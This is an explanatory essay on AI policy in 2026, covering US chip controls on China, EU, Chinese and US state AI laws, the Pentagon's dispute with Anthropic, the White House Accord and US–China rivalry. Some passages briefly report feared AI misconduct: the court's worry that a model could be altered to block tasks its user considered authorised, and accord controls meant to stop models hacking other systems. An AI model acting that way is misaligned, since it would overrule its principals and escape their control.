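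The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, because followers can learn from the leaders' models. Enforcement is also uncertain. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk notes that ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, is probably one of the largest tenants abroad. Trump has also pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for sales to China.

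Chinese companies expect to lose time. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries both reports, attributes Z.ai's delay partly to American developers' success in blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a more capable model's answers. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain why the model was already late, though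 it may delay the model further.

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Their main example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own low-level code to work around the chips' slow connections, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say that this pressure gives Chinese developers a chance to win users who care about cost. Z.ai, which sells GLM-5.4, claims that the 750-billion-parameter model matches models with two to three trillion.

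Scarcity may well have prompted these methods without helping China overall. If a Chinese developer with 10,000 chips halves the computing power needed to train a model, it can do what used to take 20,000 chips. If an American rival with 100,000 chips copies the method, it can do what used to take 200,000 and keeps its ten-to-one advantage. The controls would have backfired only if the developer could keep its method secret or if its rivals had less use for it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was restrictions on chips, not a lack of money.

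The controls also give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. But Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and people in the industry expect Chinese cloud companies to invest less in AI overall. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. It also reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 turns out well, the controls will look less effective and China will depend less on American permission.

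American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap could mean that the controls have achieved little, or that China would have caught up without them. Smuggling and renting also make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Numerical patterns in several Chinese models suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. There is good evidence that the controls changed the terms on which Chinese developers get computing power, and fairly good evidence that they are now delaying some models. This doesn't mean that the world's most advanced systems will arrive later, because American developers can still buy the chips.

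### Laws and the conduct they change

Several governments have passed laws on AI developers, and some of those laws have hardly had time to work.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main requirement | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation, and safety tests for the most powerful models | Modest: most large developers signed a code of practice |
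| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Checks on AI used in areas such as hiring and credit | Little so far |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Protection of users from dependence and other harm | Strong: large companies withdrew features |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Modest: new compliance documents |
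| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Too early |

China's rules had the most visible effect. They cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents as the rules approached. Both companies gave up a product that people were using, but because every provider in China faced the same rules, neither had to fear losing those users to a domestic rival. People can still download an open-weight model and build their own companion, so the rules changed what companies sell more than what is technically available.

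Italy provides an earlier example of quick compliance. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data.

The effect of the EU AI Act is harder to isolate. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google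 had signed the Act's code of practice well before then, but they already had safety frameworks with many of the same requirements. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act therefore probably made the biggest difference at firms that had promised least, such as xAI.

The European Union has also delayed its duties for high-risk uses of AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those due in August 2026 to December 2027, and those due in August 2027 to August 2028. Officials said that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Businesses had also complained that the rules would make Europe fall behind. Competition with other countries for investment can lead a government to weaken a rule even when it binds every firm in its market.

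#### State laws in the United States

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, but it had been publishing safety policies since 2023.

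SB 53 makes developers' voluntary frameworks enforceable but doesn't set how strict they must be. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. Without SB 53, OpenAI would have been accused only of breaking a promise. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its August 2026 run rate.

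New York's law requires similar disclosures, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers. The federal government has tried to discourage such laws through an executive order, which cannot repeal them but can make legislators more reluctant to pass new ones. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* describes the December 2025 order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous.

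### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its power as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. When they later negotiated the terms for using Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

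Neither side gave way, and in February 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never publicly done to an American company. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Congress wrote the underlying laws to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration by enemies. The label bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government said it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and feared that the company's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

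Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. A judge in California blocked one designation in March and found it unlawful in August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. The surviving designation rests on the law that could also extend the ban to civilian agencies. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

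Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon did not keep advanced AI out of the military. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. The refusal may still have affected OpenAI's terms. Critics attacked the deal, and Altman said a few days later that the company would add wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. A contract's wording matters only if somebody can check how the military uses the model, which is difficult on a classified network.

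Customers rewarded Anthropic, at least briefly, by sending Claude to the top of Apple's App Store in the days after the dispute. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, but the firm's revenue kept growing quickly. The whole Pentagon contract, even if counted in a single year, would have equaled only about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Anthropic could therefore afford to refuse, but a smaller firm that depended on government work might not have. The case is good evidence that a frontier developer can survive a fight with its own government, though other firms may still have learned to avoid one.

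### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to four layers of controls. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems.
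- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies can break the Accord without a legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator that suits it. The Accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop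 AI, and in Gan's model, audits alone would not slow the race.

Some of the signatories had already promised most of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators on 12 September, and both had internal safety teams. Meta and xAI had done less, so they would have to do more to meet the Accord's terms. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer took part.

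The companies had agreed on dates by early December. The signatories' representatives met administration officials on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of what they promised.

| Deadline | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring alignment |
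| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet |

Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a failure, and the companies had set none when they signed. But a company could meet every deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor. The audits would have more effect if auditors published their findings, or if a bad result required a company to stop training or delay a release.

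A government task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm describes the Accord as a turn towards lighter regulation, because in June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

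### Whether rivalry with China rules out restraint

American officials often justify light regulation by pointing to China. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Bessent has claimed that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI, and leading Democrats have made similar arguments. The argument depends on the assumptions that falling behind would do lasting harm, that the United States would lose its lead if it held back, and that China would refuse the same restraint.

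Arbel and Tokson mostly dispute the assumption about lasting harm. They argue that competition in AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line, so a country can only be ahead for a while. It could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival or destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, which would mean war. They also argue that knowledge about AI spreads quickly, so a country that races ahead also speeds up its rival's progress. OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model worked, but its competitors changed direction once they knew the approach could succeed.

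Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, and the models themselves, which competitors can query extensively.

Events since the article appeared in May 2026 complicate its argument. Z.ai's delay suggests that developers can slow the spread of knowledge by trying to block distillation, and the November rule may show that a lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in ideas. Even a short lead could do lasting damage if one side used it to disable the other's computers.

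The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose such AI made research ten times as fast, and the United States had it seven months before China. In those seven months, the United States would make almost six years of progress at today's pace. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate so much, because returns to research usually diminish and developers would still need more chips and electricity. They add that racing to build a system far beyond human abilities before anyone can align it would be reckless, whichever country did it. That is a strong argument against building such a system quickly, but someone who trusts American developers more than Chinese ones could still want the United States to keep its lead while both sides slow down.

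They also object that talk of a race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, which the other then sees as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It resembles the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which each firm races only because it expects the other to.

China may be willing to accept some restraint on AI. Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting at its border although its developers were short of chips, because it valued self-sufficiency more than speed. It also made its largest companies withdraw popular AI features. Washington has repeatedly blocked chip sales that American companies wanted to make. Both governments accept losses to shape AI when they care enough about the purpose, but neither has yet deliberately slowed its own most advanced developers.

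The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). A similar agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding is broader, but it concerns how militaries use AI and doesn't limit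 what developers build.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi has less to lose from his position, since a slowdown that bound both countries equally would mostly hold back the country that is ahead. A slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would be much less attractive to him, for the same reason that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The US Commerce Department had issued its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and the dispute over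 chips remained unresolved.
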